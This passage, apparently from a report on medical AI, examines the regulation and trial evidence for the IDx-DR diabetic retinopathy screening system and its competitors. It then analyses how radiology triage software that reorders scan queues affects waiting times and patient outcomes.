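FDA created a new class of device for IDx-DR, and eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, the online text of the regulation, lists the maker's obligations. The maker must test the device under the expected conditions of use, supply a training programme for operators, and measure how much results vary between users and cameras. The label must warn clinics not to use the device to screen for any other disease. The maker must also have a protocol stating how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. According to FDA's decision summary, reproduced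 in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a change of that size requires a new submission to the agency before the altered version goes on sale.

The task is closed because its inputs, outputs and standard of correctness are all fixed. But the software can enforce only some of the limits on its use. It can reject a blurred photograph, but the four photographs don't show whether a patient is pregnant or has noticed floaters. Clinic staff have to ask, and if they forget, the clinic may get an ordinary-looking result for a patient who should not have been tested.

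### The grading scale is a rule, but reading the image is not

The standard for a correct screening result looks like a rule. Specialists grade retinopathy on a numbered scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS). A patient has "more than mild" disease if the worse eye is at level 35 or higher, or if either eye has macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. One test for oedema simply measures the thickness of the central area using optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section. The patient has oedema if that area is more than 300 micrometres thick.

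Once somebody has graded both eyes, a clerk could apply this rule. Grading is the hard part. Nobody has written a rule for identifying a haemorrhage from the colours of the pixels, so the developers trained the detectors on examples. Experts don't work from a complete rule either. At the reading centre that supplied the trial's reference standard, three experienced readers grade the photographs and the majority decides, because the scale doesn't settle every case.

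In *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks recognise arrangements of pixels that go with a diagnosis, and cannot reason about how the disease damages blood vessels. IDx-DR is a partial exception, because its developers built it to detect signs that doctors have associated with retinopathy for more than a century. A specialist who disputes a result can at least look for the same signs. But the developers still trained the detectors and the step that combines them, and learned detectors can make mistakes that nobody would write into a rule. In younger people, for example, a normal membrane on the retina often reflects light strongly, and a detector can mistake it for exudates. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest this is why the system gave fewer false alarms in people over 65.

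Only the last step of the task is rule-bound, and no program can check a grade against the photograph the way it can check a roster against its rules.

### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices across the United States enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy, and 892 completed all procedures. After the AI test, a certified photographer took an OCT scan and stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the test's images. The Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, a laboratory that grades images for major eye trials, assessed them without seeing the software's results.

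Forty people had no completed grading from the reading centre, and the software could not give a result for another 33. That left 819.

| | Reading centre found more than mild disease | Reading centre did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not | 25 | 556 |

The raw sensitivity is 173 out of 198, or 87.4 per cent, and the raw specificity is 556 out of 621, or 89.5 per cent. The published headline figures, 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, come from a statistical model. It adjusts the specificity because, partway through the trial, the practices began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of disease. The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 people with a completed grading, an "imageability" of 96.1 per cent.

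Both accuracy figures exceeded their targets of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true value could be below the target. The trial passed its formal test, which required only ruling out a sensitivity of 75 per cent.

The 40 missing gradings add more uncertainty. In the worst case, which is very unlikely, the software was wrong about all 40 people. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that its sensitivity would then be 80.7 per cent and its specificity 89.8 per cent.

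The software mostly missed less severe cases, which is reassuring. It detected everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. It also detected 28 of the 29 people whose photographs showed clinically significant macular oedema. At least 24 of the 25 people it missed must therefore have been at the lowest level that counted as disease, with no significant oedema visible in the photographs. It did worse when OCT was the test for oedema, detecting 16 of 19 cases.

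OCT also revealed a weakness in the reference standard. The expert readers found only 6 of those 19 cases from photographs alone. What counts as an error therefore depends partly on which instrument the trial uses to define the disease and which images the experts grade. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97 per cent sensitivity in a laboratory study, where the experts graded the same pictures as the software. In the clinics, the software was compared with experts who had better photographs and could see more of the retina.

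Doctors may miss more cases than the software does. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 per cent against the same scale. These figures suggest that an ordinary eye examination would be a poor way to check IDx-DR's results, but they are not a direct comparison with IDx-DR because the doctors saw different patients under different conditions.

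Michael Abràmoff, the trial's lead author, was the founder and president of IDx (University of Iowa Research Park, 2018), which paid for the trial, so he had a strong interest in the outcome. The design offered some protection against bias. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to the system, images and results until the data were final, and the reading centre was independent.

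### Results for 1,000 people

The table applies the headline sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people who all get a result. The first column of figures uses the trial's published prevalence of 23.8 per cent, and the second uses 5 per cent.

| | Prevalence 23.8% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with more than mild disease | 238 | 50 |
| Cases found | 208 | 44 |
| Cases missed | 30 | 6 |
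| Healthy people referred needlessly | 71 | 88 |
| Healthy people cleared | 691 | 862 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 75% | 33% |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 96% | 99% |

"Healthy" here includes people with mild retinopathy, who need only yearly tests. At the worst-case sensitivity, missed cases in the first column would rise from 30 to 46.

Figures at most clinics should fall between the two columns. The trial's prevalence was high partly because of the targeted recruitment. Of the 500 analysable participants whom the practices had enrolled in the ordinary way, 97 (about 19 per cent) had more than mild disease. A later trial of a competing system found 12 per cent.

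The 30 people whose disease the software misses get the same report as the 691 it correctly clears, and the same advice to come back in 12 months. The software has been validated statistically, but there is no check on each result, so the clinic cannot know whom to call back. To find the missed cases, it would have to send everyone for the specialist imaging that the test is supposed to make unnecessary.

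Repeating the test straight away would probably not find the missed cases either. In a separate study, described in Innolitics' copy of the decision summary, operators put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, using two cameras. For 23 of them, every usable set of photographs gave the same result. For the remaining person, one result in ten differed. Such consistency is good in a medical device, but it also means that the software may well misread the same eye again. The study gives no reason to expect errors to be independent from one test to the next. If they were, two tests would miss only about 1.6 per cent of cases (12.8 per cent of 12.8 per cent).

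A test one year later is more useful, because the disease may have become easier to detect. When FDA weighed the risks, it reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings give further chances to find it. Practice in England supports this reasoning. According to Babić and colleagues, since October 2023 the national programme has waited two years before retesting people with two clear results in a row, because within a year very few of them develop disease that needs referral.

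FDA's other reason is weaker. It expected that some patients the device missed would have their disease found at their annual eye examination, which they should keep attending according to the label. But FDA had justified the device partly by pointing out that half of patients skip those examinations. These patients benefit most from a test in their usual clinic, but they are also the least likely to have an eye doctor correct a wrong result.

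False alarms do less harm. A healthy person with a positive result sees an eye care professional, who can rule out disease before any treatment begins. The FDA saw no significant risk in these visits, since guidelines already recommend a yearly examination. But they use up appointments, and at 5 per cent prevalence two out of three referrals would be unnecessary.

### Glaucoma and macular disease outside the task

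A specialist who examines a patient for retinopathy may notice signs of other diseases, but IDx-DR has no output for them. In the pivotal trial, the reading centre noted enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. The software did not flag 6 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of people with this sign have some form of glaucoma, which would mean about 2 of those 6, among 819 participants.

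The reading centre also found drusen (deposits under the retina) or thinning of the layer beneath the retina in 26 people. Both can be signs of age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. The software did not flag 13 of the 26. The people it did flag, in either group, received a positive result for retinopathy, so a referral would have revealed any other disease only by chance.

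The trial was too small to measure these rates well, and none of these results was an error by the standard of the task. But people can easily take "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy" to mean "your eyes are healthy", especially just after having their eyes photographed. The label therefore states that the test does not screen for glaucoma, and FDA advises patients to have a complete eye examination at ages 40 and 60 and whenever they have symptoms.

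The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for retinal screening software lists one adverse-event report, from 2025, which mentions glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. The report does not show that any software caused harm. But the low number of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who later develops glaucoma may never connect it with an old screening result for a different disease.

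Closing the task made IDx-DR's accuracy measurable, but it also left out part of what an eye examination covers. The loss is small for someone who would otherwise have had no examination, but larger for someone who stops seeing an eye doctor because the clinic now offers a quick test.

### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

Two competing systems later reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The FDA cleared one of them, Eyenuk's EyeArt, on 3 August 2020, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt*. Hanhart and colleagues report that EyeArt's pivotal trial found a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a specificity of 88 per cent for more than mild retinopathy, and 92 and 94 per cent for sight-threatening disease.

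The other is AEYE Health's AEYE-DS, which first received clearance in November 2022, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues published the full results of its pivotal studies in August 2026, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. In all three studies, novice operators took only one photograph of each eye. The reference standard closely resembled the one in the IDx-DR trial.

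| Study and camera | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1, desktop | 93% (83–97%) | 91% | 60% |
| AEYE-2, handheld | 92% (79–97%) | 94% | 68% |
| AEYE-3, handheld | 93% (80–97%) | 89% | 53% |

The software gave a result for about 99 per cent of people in each study, and roughly nine in ten did not need eye drops. Like IDx-DR, it detected everyone at level 43 or higher.

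These results are good, but they come from small samples. The percentages for AEYE-1 correspond to 53 detected cases out of 57. The paper's title refers to more than 1,200 patients, but all 317 people in the second study had also taken part in the first, so the three studies screened fewer than 900 different people.

The data do not establish that AEYE Health's system is more sensitive than IDx-DR. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, conclude that it is, at 93 per cent against 86 to 87, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the trials had different patients and different shares of people with disease. Any system will look more sensitive in a trial where most of the sick people have severe retinopathy, which is easier to see.

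A fair head-to-head comparison would run the competing algorithms on the same patients and score them against the same gradings. It would also count the patients for whom each system gave no result, since a system can appear more accurate if it gives no result for the hardest photographs. The AEYE studies used the term "head-to-head" for comparisons between one product and a reading centre. A clinic cannot determine which product is better by comparing percentages from their separate trials.

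AEYE-2 allows a rough comparison between cameras, since its participants also had desktop photographs taken. Accuracy held up on the handheld camera, although two operators examining the same person got the same result slightly less often, about 95 per cent of the time compared with 98 per cent on the desktop model. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues cite another maker's handheld system with a sensitivity of only 81 per cent and a specificity of 82 per cent. The intended use names particular cameras because performance can vary between them.

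### Trials of screening in clinics

Even an accurate test helps only the people who take it. In the ACCESS trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) measured whether AI screening gets more people examined. They randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI test during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor with extra education about why screening mattered.

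All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination. In the other group, 18 of 82 (22 per cent) did so within six months. Much of the difference comes from where the test took place. People in the AI group were already at the clinic, while the others had to make another appointment and travel to it. The trial had no group whose photographs were taken at the same clinic but graded by a person, so its results cannot separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of having a camera at the clinic.

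Follow-up after a positive result was less complete. The software flagged 25 people, of whom 16 saw an eye care professional within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this 64 per cent with the 22 per cent in the referral group, but people in that group had not been warned that they might have eye disease. A better comparison is with remote screening programmes, where patients get their results days later. In the studies the paper cites, only 5 to 30 per cent of patients referred by those programmes see an eye doctor. An immediate result probably helps, though 9 of the 25 people flagged did not go within six months.

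Many of the referrals were also unnecessary. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs put the software's sensitivity at 100 per cent and its specificity at 78.9 per cent, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. The participants' age may be part of the reason, since all of them were under 22, the minimum age for the software's intended use. The software still gave a result for every participant. The researchers knew the participants were below the minimum age and had tested the software's accuracy in young people beforehand, but a busy clinic might overlook the age limit.

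The second randomised trial measured specialists' time. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, studied an eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists and more patients than they could see. The researchers randomly assigned whole clinic days to use AI results (51 days) or not (54 days). On AI days, eligible patients with a negative result could go home without seeing a specialist.

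On AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, compared with 1.14 on the other days, an increase of 40 per cent. The whole gain came from the 331 patients whose visits the AI test completed. Specialists saw patients with diabetes at the same rate of 1.12 an hour on both kinds of day, with 858 patients in 763 hours on AI days and 920 in 819 hours on the others.

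That is a real gain only if those 331 people were safe to send home. Measured against human graders, the software had a sensitivity of 93.9 per cent and a specificity of 84.0 per cent in this trial. If those rates held on AI days, the software missed disease in roughly 6 of the 331. In return, specialists spent their time on patients with more complex conditions. But they did not schedule more treatments per day, so the trial shows that access to appointments improved, but not whether more people got treatment that saved their sight.

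Each trial has at least one author affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, and Abràmoff is an author of both. Independent groups should repeat the randomised comparisons, although these ties do not make the results wrong. Babić and colleagues point out a more basic gap: there is still very little randomised evidence that AI screening preserves vision better than standard care.

### Photographs that give no result

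The pivotal trial's low failure rate depended on dilating eye drops, which 23.6 per cent of participants needed before the software gave a result. Many clinics would rather avoid the drops because they take time and blur the patient's vision. Hanhart and colleagues report that in practice between 12 and 43 per cent of images are ungradable when clinics photograph undilated eyes, compared with 3.4 per cent with dilation. Cloudy lenses and small pupils are common causes, so older patients' images are ungradable more often.

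At those rates, 120 to 430 of every 1,000 patients would need a retest or referral because their photographs were poor. At 5 per cent prevalence, the software would refer only 132 of the 1,000 for suspected disease, even if every photograph were usable. A clinic could therefore spend more effort on failed tests than on positive ones. The AEYE-DS results suggest that newer systems may reduce the problem, but they came from trials in which staff could still use dilating drops if needed.

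The quality check is the closest thing this task has to a check on each output. It tests every set of photographs before the software gives a diagnosis, and it catches the cases the software is least fit to judge. But it only establishes that the photographs are good enough to read, and the software can still give a wrong diagnosis from a sharp, well-lit picture.

Reporting that an image is insufficient helps only if people act on the report. In the pivotal trial, 10 of the 33 people with insufficient images had more than mild retinopathy. A clinic that recorded these results as negative would miss a group at least as likely to have the disease as everyone else. The FDA label requires an immediate retest or referral, and the Croatian proposal treats an ungradable image as a reason to refer. Someone at the clinic has to keep a list of these patients and check that each one gets a proper examination.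 The same person could follow up positive results, since more than a third of the patients whom the software flagged in ACCESS had not seen an eye care professional six months later.

### Uptake and liability

Few American patients have had an AI eye test. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, put the share at less than 0.1 per cent of all screenings, even though insurers pay for it. They blame the time, dilation and desktop cameras that older systems need, which their own product is designed to avoid. Hanhart and colleagues report the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR. Both figures can be true if most of those clinics test few patients. There is still a need for such tests. At the American Academy of Ophthalmology's meeting in October 2026, a Boston ophthalmologist presented AI as a way to reduce inequalities in eye care that persist even in a city full of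 doctors (Bonavitacola, 2026, in *AAO 2026*).

European programmes increasingly favour a different arrangement, in which software sorts the photographs and human graders review those that may show disease. Photographs that look clearly normal may get a lighter review or none. In Scotland, early data from a pilot suggest that this could cut the graders' work by 40 to 50 per cent without losing sensitivity. Babić and colleagues describe the arrangement as keeping a human safeguard. Reviewing the flagged photographs protects patients from needless referrals, but if nobody looks at the photographs that the software clears, a missed case gets no more human attention than it would with IDx-DR. To find missed disease, graders would need to review at least some of the cleared photographs.

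The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract for the system's diagnostic errors. Hanhart and colleagues call this exceptional, since most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with doctors. Accepting liability makes more sense here because a primary care doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph cannot catch a mistake, while the company chose the threshold and knows roughly how many misses to expect. The company can also price the risk more easily because the task is closed, so it knows which patients, camera and disease the contract covers.

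That reasoning applies only within the system's intended use. If a clinic tests a patient who has floaters, or never follows up on an ungradable image, the clinic is at fault, and a contract covering diagnostic errors may not apply. The European Union has no settled legal framework for deciding who is responsible for a missed diagnosis.

A patient can also make a claim only if someone discovers that the screening missed disease. That may not happen until a later test finds it, a year or more afterwards, and by then it may be unclear whether the disease was visible in the original photographs. Clinics can help settle this by keeping the photographs so that an expert can grade them again.

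## Software that moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue

Hospitals use *worklist prioritisation* software to analyse scans that are waiting for a radiologist and move any with signs of an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a miss usually does much less harm than one by IDx-DR. When IDx-DR misses a case of eye disease, the patient goes home and may not have another test for a year.

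The FDA authorised the first such product, which alerts doctors to possible strokes, through the De Novo route in 2018 (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, 2023). In January 2020 the agency published general requirements for this type of software (*Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software*, 2020), and later products have needed only 510(k) clearance. The FDA had cleared more than 87 of them by November 2025 (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, 2025).

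### What the software may and may not do

The regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, lets the software notify chosen clinicians that a scan may need urgent review. The software may not mark a suspicious spot on the image or direct anyone's attention to it. Under the regulation, it "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the hospital's ordinary process remains the default for every scan. If the software fails, radiologists read scans in their usual order.

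Innolitics reproduces this text alongside FDA's 2020 clearance of CuraRad-ICH, a typical product. CuraRad-ICH analyses CT scans of adults' heads, taken without contrast dye, for acute intracranial haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull) and gives only a yes-or-no result. According to the intended-use statement, doctors should not base clinical decisions on that result alone, and the product is not "intended to rule out hemorrhage or otherwise preclude clinical assessment". A radiologist therefore still has to read the scans it does not flag.

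Moving urgent scans up the queue is a closed task but, like retinal screening, not a rule-bound one. The maker tested CuraRad-ICH on 388 scans from 296 imaging centres and found a sensitivity of 90.6 per cent and a specificity of 93.1 per cent. More than half of those scans showed bleeding, far more than a hospital normally sees. At that sensitivity and specificity, 70 per cent of flagged scans actually show bleeding if 15 per cent of all scans do, but only 12 per cent if 1 per cent of all scans do.

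The regulation also requires evidence that the product will provide effective triage, such as faster review of urgent scans. The summary for CuraRad-ICH reports its accuracy and processing time, which averaged 43 seconds. A hospital cannot tell from these figures how much sooner a radiologist will read an urgent scan, because that depends mostly on the queue.

### A worked example of the queue

Suppose an average of ten scans arrive each hour, one in ten of them urgent, and a single radiologist can read an average of twelve an hour. Arrivals and reading times are random, so a queue forms whenever several scans arrive together or one takes a long time to read. If the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, each waits 25 minutes on average.

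Software with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity would flag 9 of the 10 urgent scans in every 100, and also 9 of the other 90. The radiologist would finish the current scan, read any flagged scans, and then return to the rest.

Let ρ be the share of time for which the radiologist is busy, which is 10 ÷ 12. Let f be the share of time spent on flagged scans, which is 18 per cent of that, or 0.15. An average reading takes 5 minutes. If arrivals and reading times follow the standard random patterns of queueing theory, the formulas that Mastrianni and colleagues use reduce to these:

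average wait without software = 5ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) = 25 minutes

average wait of a flagged scan = 5ρ ÷ (1 − f) = 4.9 minutes

average wait of an unflagged scan = 5ρ ÷ [(1 − f) × (1 − ρ)] = 29.4 minutes

The term 5ρ is the average time until the radiologist finishes the current scan, and the divisors allow for other scans that go first. An urgent scan that the software misses waits about 4 minutes longer than it would have without the software. Urgent scans, including the missed ones, wait 7 minutes on average, nearly 18 minutes less than without the software.

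The average wait over all scans is still 25 minutes, because the software doesn't add any reading time. It shifts waiting from flagged scans to unflagged ones. An unflagged scan waits 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as long as before (the third formula divided by the first), which is 18 per cent longer here.

The next table changes one thing at a time. Waits are in minutes.

| Situation | Without software | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
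|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scans an hour, as above | 25 | 4.9 | 29 |
| Quiet: four scans an hour | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Near capacity: 11.5 scans an hour | 115 | 5.8 | 139 |
| Ten scans an hour, specificity only 50% | 25 | 7.6 | 45 |

In the quiet department, a flag saves less than a minute because there is hardly any queue. In the department near capacity, a flag saves almost two hours, but an emergency the software misses waits 24 minutes longer than it would without the software. In the last row, the software flags more than half of all scans. Flagged scans still move up, but a missed emergency waits 20 minutes longer. If the software flagged everything, every scan would wait 25 minutes again.

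FDA researchers developed this method because studies of such products had focused on diagnostic accuracy. Thompson, Levine and colleagues assumed that the radiologist stops reading the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. In the example above, flagged scans would then wait less than a minute and unflagged ones about 30 minutes. In their own example, one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan. The software saves patients with the disease a few minutes if the radiologist is busy 30 per cent of the time, and about 36 minutes at 80 per cent. The paper's text also gives "about an hour" for the 80 per cent case, but that can't be right, because the average wait there without software is 40 minutes.

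The assumption that radiologists would otherwise read scans in order of arrival inflates the software's calculated benefit, because many hospitals already put emergency patients first.

### Products that look for several conditions

The early products each looked for a single emergency. A recent one, a2z-Unified-Triage, analyses CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for seven conditions at once: inflammation of the gallbladder, pancreas or bowel pouches; a blocked small bowel; free air in the abdomen; a swollen kidney; and an unruptured aneurysm (a bulge in the main artery).

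In the maker's test, radiologists established the right answers for 675 scans from 12 sites. *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (Shrestha, 2025) lists results for several settings. At the balanced setting, or the only setting where just one is listed, sensitivity and specificity each range from 89 to 98 per cent, depending on the condition.

These figures resemble those of a single-condition product, but each of the seven checks can raise its own false alarm. If the errors were independent, about 29 per cent of patients with none of the conditions would be flagged for something, because the seven specificities multiply to 71 per cent. The errors probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but it can't fall below 11 per cent, the false-alarm rate for free air alone. If a department flagged 30 per cent of its scans, an unflagged scan in the worked example would wait 33 minutes instead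 of 25. Hospitals considering such a product should therefore ask what share of all scans it will flag.

Every scan the software moves up the queue pushes others back. According to Shrestha, the maker states in its summary that the product does not de-prioritise any case, which is true in the sense that the software never marks a scan as unimportant.

The conditions this software flags are also becoming less urgent. A burst aneurysm can kill within minutes, but one that has not burst can often wait for planned treatment. Another product that Innolitics lists under the same regulation prioritises routine screening mammograms. A hospital that uses several such tools has to decide whether a scan flagged for a swollen kidney should go ahead of an unflagged scan from a car crash. The software cannot make that decision, because it depends on which delays the hospital is willing to accept.

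Shrestha expects many more of these products. He thinks a2z-Unified-Triage probably contains a general model that could recognise far more than seven conditions but is restricted to a narrow set of outputs. The maker doesn't say so in its summary, and Shrestha works for a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications. But the approach would fit the regulation, since a maker can close the task by limiting the outputs, whatever the model could otherwise do. The clearance includes a plan for retraining the model and changing how it processes scans, but not for adding conditions. The software can also identify the image slices on which a finding appears. This is for information only, but it comes close to directing the radiologist to a location, so that boundary is less clear.

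Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a department that runs several tools together. In one scenario, radiologists read scans from patients with a blocked brain artery, bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering (subdural haemorrhage), or subarachnoid haemorrhage, another kind of bleeding that the researchers ranked as more urgent than subdural. One tool looks for the blocked artery and another for subdural haemorrhage, but none looks for subarachnoid haemorrhage. Patients with the two targeted conditions got their results sooner, and those with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer.

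Ranking the flags by urgency, with suspected blocked arteries ahead of suspected bleeds, did not help these patients, because most of them had no flag. A less accurate bleed-detection tool did help them, because it flagged some of their scans by mistake. The researchers have not confirmed these results in a real department, where they would need to know every patient's condition and when each scan entered and left the queue. But an evaluation that counts only patients with the targeted disease would miss this harm.

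### Lung clots and the effect of staffing

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) tested the queueing model against hospital records. The researchers studied 11,252 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung arteries, from before and after an academic hospital introduced software from the company Aidoc. For patients who had a clot, they measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report.

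| | Before | After | Saving | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (not significant) | 2.1 min |

The difference fits the theory. On the study's figures, three radiologists would be busy about 95 per cent of the time in working hours and 64 per cent at other times. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had no record of how many radiologists were available at any moment. The department told them it was usually three or four. The predictions in the table assume three, and with four the model predicts almost no saving even in working hours.

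The researchers excluded nearly a third of the original scans because the scan time, which staff had entered by hand, was later than the report time. The study was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the saving.

Differences in staffing may explain why earlier studies of lung clots disagree. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues cite three studies of patients with suspected clots. One found a significant saving of 12 minutes, and the other two found no significant saving. The results vary even more for clots found by chance on scans for other diseases, which often wait in a slow queue. In one study the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, while another found no significant change.

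### Brain haemorrhage

Results for haemorrhage also depend on how long the patient would have waited without the software. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports how long scans at an academic medical centre waited before a radiologist opened them.

| Where the patient was | Scans flagged | Median wait, flagged | Median wait, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 201 of 3,599 | 14 min | 16 min |
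| Hospital ward | 1,457 of 3,587 | 298 min | 298 min |
| Outpatient clinic | 39 of 418 | 35 min | 326 min |

Emergency patients with a flag waited almost as long as those without one, because radiologists were already opening emergency scans within about a quarter of an hour. Outpatients with a flag waited nearly five hours less, but there were only 39 of them. On the wards, the software flagged 41 per cent of scans, probably because many patients were having repeat scans of a bleed that their doctors already knew about. The median wait there was the same with or without a flag, though the average was 38 minutes shorter with one. When almost half the scans in a queue are flagged, a flag gives each one little priority. These figures compare flagged and unflagged scans while the software was running, so they do not show how long either group would have waited without it.

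The largest improvement also came from a slow queue. According to the review *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU*, Arbabshirani and colleagues ran a system for three months, and it changed 60 scans from routine to urgent. The median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19. The software also found five haemorrhages that people had missed.

A larger prospective study found no benefit from Aidoc's haemorrhage software. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham evaluated it on nearly 10,000 head CT scans from 2021, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Enesco reports in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* that reports on scans with bleeding took an average of 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 with it. Radiologists' specificity was 99.8 per cent without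 the software and 99.3 with it, which means about 2 and 7 false diagnoses of bleeding, respectively, per 1,000 scans without bleeding.

That last result matters because prioritisation is supposed to affect only how soon a radiologist reads a scan. Shrestha argues, plausibly, that such software is less likely to bias the radiologist than software that draws boxes on the image. But a radiologist who opens a flagged scan already knows that the software marked it for possible bleeding. In Alabama, the flags may have led some radiologists to report bleeding that was not there.

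How much time the software saves depends on whether a radiologist is free to respond. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a study of 375 emergency patients, the AI result took an average of 12 minutes and the radiologist's took 71, so an instant response to the AI could save at most 59 minutes on average.

### Stroke treatment

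The strongest evidence that the software helps patients comes from stroke, where it alerts a whole treatment team. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can remove it with a device threaded through the blood vessels, usually from the groin. This procedure, called a thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, ran a randomised trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area. All four were already sending scans to software from the company Viz.ai, but they began receiving its alerts one centre at a time. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had many trainees to prepare.

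The trial analysed 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, treatment began 11.2 minutes sooner with the software (95 per cent interval 4.2 to 18.2). Without the software, the median time from arrival to the start of treatment was 100 minutes.

It is unclear how much of this came from detecting the clot. The alerts went to doctors' phones through an app that also let the team view the scans and message one another. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues think that easier coordination may have helped, and that teams may have worked faster because colleagues could see how long they were taking. The trial cannot separate these effects from the effect of the AI because no group had the messaging without the AI.

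The trial also did not show that patients recovered better. At 90 days, 42 per cent of patients in the software group could live independently, compared with 32 per cent of the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to detect the benefit one would expect from 11 minutes. Deaths fell from 31 to 13 per cent, far more than 11 minutes could plausibly account for, and the researchers had no clear explanation. The two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

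The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it also left out anyone whose stroke both the software and the doctors missed. It did not count the time staff spent on false alerts.

Before-and-after studies also found shorter delays. One, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, followed 262 patients and found that treatment started 15 minutes sooner at the main hospital and that transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, report faster treatment among 222 patients at another centre, though one author works for Viz.ai. Hospitals are always trying to shorten this delay, partly because their certification depends on it, so such studies can credit the software with gains that came from other changes.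 The Houston trial randomised its centres for this reason.

### Lung cancer and the rest of the pathway

The largest recent trial, LungIMPACT, took place in England, outside the FDA's authority. It randomised more than 93,000 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five hospital trusts, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. For some of these X-rays, AI flagged the abnormal ones so that a radiologist could read them first.

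When AI prioritized chest X-rays, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But patients did not get a diagnosis significantly sooner, and their cancers were at similar stages when doctors found them. ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) reports that the median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days with or without AI prioritization.

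A saving of 13 hours could not have made much difference, because the median time from X-ray to diagnosis for patients with cancer in the AI group was 44 days, and 13 hours is about 1 per cent of that. Most of the delay came after the report, while patients waited for referrals and further tests. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting. In Houston, by contrast, the alert reached the people who would carry out the treatment, and minutes were a meaningful share of the total delay.

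### Why a mistake usually costs only time

A wrong flag delays other patients slightly, and a missed emergency waits a little longer than it would have without the software. In both cases a radiologist still reads the scan. The hospital therefore has a human reading to compare with every output, which a clinic using IDx-DR lacks. By matching flags against radiologists' reports each month, the hospital can count the emergencies the software missed and notice drift without ordering extra tests. The comparison is imperfect because radiologists make mistakes and may have seen the flag first. Still, nobody needs to approve each change to the queue, so light oversight of the software is reasonable as long as radiologists keep reading every scan in full.

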